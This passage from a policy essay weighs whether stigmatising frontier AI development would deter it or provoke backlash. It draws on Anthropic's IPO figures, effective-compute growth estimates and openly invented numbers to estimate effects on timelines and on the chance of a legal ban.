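Spending on computing has grown too. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025 on computing to train and run its models, three times as much as in 2024, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). It then spent roughly $14 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*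 (2026) reports that the company has also agreed to pay Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is available, which comes to about $37 billion a year.

These figures don't rule out deterrence, because Anthropic might have grown even faster if everyone had approved of it. They also don't show a backlash, because Anthropic's revenue was growing more than tenfold a year, and a company growing that fast buys computers whether or not anyone is shaming it.

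### Ninety-three pages of warnings

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus covered risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies always list risks, but SpaceX used only 38 pages. If warnings deter investors, this filing was a good opportunity to observe that effect.

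Investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares anyway, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever, and seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The asset manager BlackRock asked for about $10 billion of shares and got half, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. So if a disapproving fund had refused $5 billion of shares, BlackRock would probably have bought them, and Anthropic would have raised just as much.

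Investors did become less enthusiastic that autumn, but apparently not because of the warnings. By September 30, news outlets had already reported on a leaked prospectus and its discussion of existential risk. In early October, prospective buyers still thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered this estimate to about $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month, and to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on November 5.

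Fear of regulation may have contributed to that fall, which came two days after the midterm elections. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* lists a possible crackdown by a Democratic Congress among investors' worries, along with market volatility and growing public hostility to AI. But investors were also asking whether the money going into data centres would earn a return, and that concern alone could explain the fall.

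Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could lead to "broad reputational damage to the AI industry, public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Its lawyers apparently think disapproval would cost the company money mainly by leading to new laws. If they are right, even an investor who doesn't care about morality should watch the campaign for a taboo.

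Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, Google and Microsoft, which all make or provide what Anthropic needs, were among the buyers of the $26 billion of shares. A supplier that owns part of its customer has an extra reason to keep supplying it, which weakens Miller's hope that suppliers would abandon AI companies. Index funds were also expected to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, and they buy whatever is in the index regardless of stigma.

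### A calculation with invented numbers

Let *D* be the share of effort that a stigma deters, and *B* the extra effort it provokes, as a share of what there would be without it. These are the earlier *d* and *b* divided by *N*. Then

*B* = share of people provoked × share of their effort that is new × resources each commands relative to the average.

The second factor is needed because many people who get angry were already contributing. If an engineer at OpenAI reads that he is a traitor to his species and carries on out of spite, he adds something only if he does more than he would have anyway, such as working an extra day a week or talking a friend into joining. Similarly, *D* should count only the effort that is lost. If a deterred researcher's replacement is 90% as good, the company loses a tenth of her contribution.

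All the numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose a stigma provokes 5% of the people in the field, 20% of their effort is new, and they have average resources. Then the backlash, *B*, is 5% × 20% × 1, or 1%. If the deterrent, *D*, is 3%, it outweighs the backlash, and the stigma reduces total effort by 2%.

Now suppose the same number of people are provoked, but they have ten times the average resources. *B* rises to 10%, well above *D*, and total effort grows by 7%. With these figures, the backlash exceeds the deterrent when the people provoked have more than three times the average resources.

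This is why a few rich defiers would matter more than a crowd of online supporters. Suppose the field employs 10,000 people and spends $100 billion a year, or $10 million per person. A billionaire who adds $5 billion a year in response to criticism is 0.01% of the people, but all of his spending is new and it is 500 times the average per person, so he raises *B* by 5 percentage points. A hundred thousand supporters who each buy a $20-a-month chatbot subscription in protest would add $24 million a year, or about 0.02% of the field's spending.

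Such a billionaire is hard to find. Andreessen is the obvious candidate, but his firm was investing in AI before anyone tried to shame him, so little of that effort is new. Musk, who has more money than anyone else in the industry, endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. The taboo might also shrink the fortune of a billionaire who made his money in AI. Each of Anthropic's seven founders was worth over $20 billion after the IPO, but mostly in company stock, which would be worth much less if the company's work became shameful and illegal.

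### Days, months and years

Percentages of effort are easier to picture when converted into time. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms need only about a third as much for the same result. Together, these changes multiply effective compute by about 11 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which they round down to 10. Genewein and most of the others work at Google DeepMind, and they stress that each factor is uncertain.

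If effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a cut in effort reduces effective compute in proportion, then losing a fraction *x* of the effort delays development by log₁₀(1/(1 − *x*)) years. The 2% reduction in the first example delays superintelligence by about three days, and the 7% increase in the second brings it forward by about eleven days. Even an enforced taboo that removed 40% of the effort would delay it by less than three months, and Amodei's extra year would require removing 90%.

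This calculation is too pessimistic about deterrence because it treats the taboo as a single cut, after which growth continues as before. If a taboo stopped spending from growing, effective compute would grow only about 4.5 times a year, and a tenfold gain would take about 18 months instead of 12. Deterring researchers could also slow the improvement of algorithms. Still, the calculation suggests that a stigma that changed a few per cent of careers, in either direction, would hardly affect the date unless it also stopped growth or led to a law.

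### Who could build in defiance

The calculation so far assumes that any extra effort helps build superintelligence. That is reasonable while superintelligence is legal, because a provoked engineer can join an existing company. If it were banned, defiers would need to assemble a whole project, and a project below a certain size would produce nothing.

Outsiders estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, finished in 2022. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues note, so they should now exceed 10²⁷. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, might do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for about $2 an hour. At those rates, a run of 10²⁷ operations would cost about $1.4 billion and need roughly 290,000 chips for 100 days. Newer chips would reduce both the cost and the number of chips, but failed runs, experiments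 and salaries would add a lot to the cost. The total is consistent with a 2024 projection by researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks such trends, that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

Only the frontier developers, the largest cloud companies, wealthy governments and perhaps a few individuals could develop superintelligence illegally. If 100,000 accelerationists gave $1,000 each, they would have about 7% of the money for one training run, and they would also need someone to rent them the chips.

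Some frontier developers would also struggle to defy a ban. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and each of them could cut off what it supplies. Google and SpaceXAI would be better placed because they own data centres, but the police would know where those are. All of these developers also need new chips, and Anthropic told investors that it depends heavily on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Stolen or published model weights would remove many of these obstacles, since copying a model costs almost nothing.

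The temporary pause in the House bill would be much easier to defy than its ban on superintelligence. The pause starts at 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of the run described above. By the same arithmetic, a run of that size would cost about $14 million and need about 3,000 chips for 100 days. Thousands of companies could afford that, and so could a moderately rich enthusiast.

Falling costs would gradually create the same problem for the ban. If hardware and algorithms keep improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues give, training a model of a given ability becomes about 4.5 times cheaper each year, so a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in under five years. The cheaper run wouldn't produce superintelligence if today's largest runs don't. But if superintelligence needed a $50 billion run today, the cost would fall to about $120 million in four years.

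The algorithms improve largely because thousands of people work on them at the companies a taboo would restrain. If a taboo ended that work and only hardware kept getting better, the fall from $1 billion to $1 million would take 17 years. A taboo that deters researchers therefore also keeps future defiers out for longer, a benefit that *D* doesn't include.

### Losing the law

The backlash could matter most by making an enforced taboo less likely, even if it inspires nobody to build superintelligence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an enforced taboo would cut effort by 40% and has a 50% chance of happening, so the expected deterrence is 20%. If shaming provokes enough opposition to lower that chance to 30%, the expected deterrence falls to 12%. That loss of 8 percentage points is four times what the stigma gained in the first example.

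With those figures, a drop of only 5 points in the chance of enforcement would cancel the 2% that the stigma gained directly. A campaigner who deters a few engineers but loses a few senators' votes may therefore do more harm than good. The loss could also come early, because people seem to resist a restriction most while it is still uncertain, which is when legislators are deciding how to vote.

But shaming could also make a law more likely, as Miller expects. If it raised the chance from 50% to 60%, the expected deterrence would rise to 24%. The arithmetic doesn't show whether shaming makes a law more or less likely, so its effect on voters and legislators matters more than its effect on engineers. Miller and his critics have much more to say about engineers.

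### Which numbers are guesses

The resources people command are the best-documented part of the calculation. Company accounts show that a few organizations do most of the spending, so who is provoked almost certainly matters more than how many people are. Estimates of the minimum scale are also fairly well supported for today's models, to within a factor of several, but nobody knows what superintelligence would cost.

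There is indirect evidence for *D*. Some workers demand extra pay for immoral jobs, and some investors avoid disreputable shares, though economists disagree about how much difference that makes. For AI, the evidence is a few resignations, and Coxon resigned because of the danger. The 3% is therefore a guess, and the Anthropic share sale suggests that the figure is currently close to zero for capital.

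The share of people provoked and the share of their effort that is new are pure guesses. Laboratory experiments on reactance have measured anger and desire, not hours worked or dollars invested. The best-known people who took pride in defying the AI safety movement were mostly investors, writers and a chip designer, which suggests that 5% is too high for people who train frontier models. But this evidence could miss people who joined a company out of defiance, since they would have little reason to say so in a job interview.

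The 40% cut from an enforced taboo depends mainly on how many countries enforce it. If only the United States enforced it, developers in other countries would continue and could hire some of the Americans who lost their jobs. If China enforced it too, the cut could be far more than 40%, since nearly all the companies and governments with enough chips are in those two countries or depend on suppliers the two countries can pressure.

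The fall from 50% to 30% is invented as well, and the events of late 2026 don't support it. The industry's super PAC spent heavily and lost its riskiest bets, and Common Dreams reported that Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to ban superintelligence after the election. The chance of a law seems to have risen while condemnation of the industry grew, although data centres and Trump's unpopularity probably did more to decide the vote. That chance is probably still well below 50% while Trump, who opposes a ban, can veto one.
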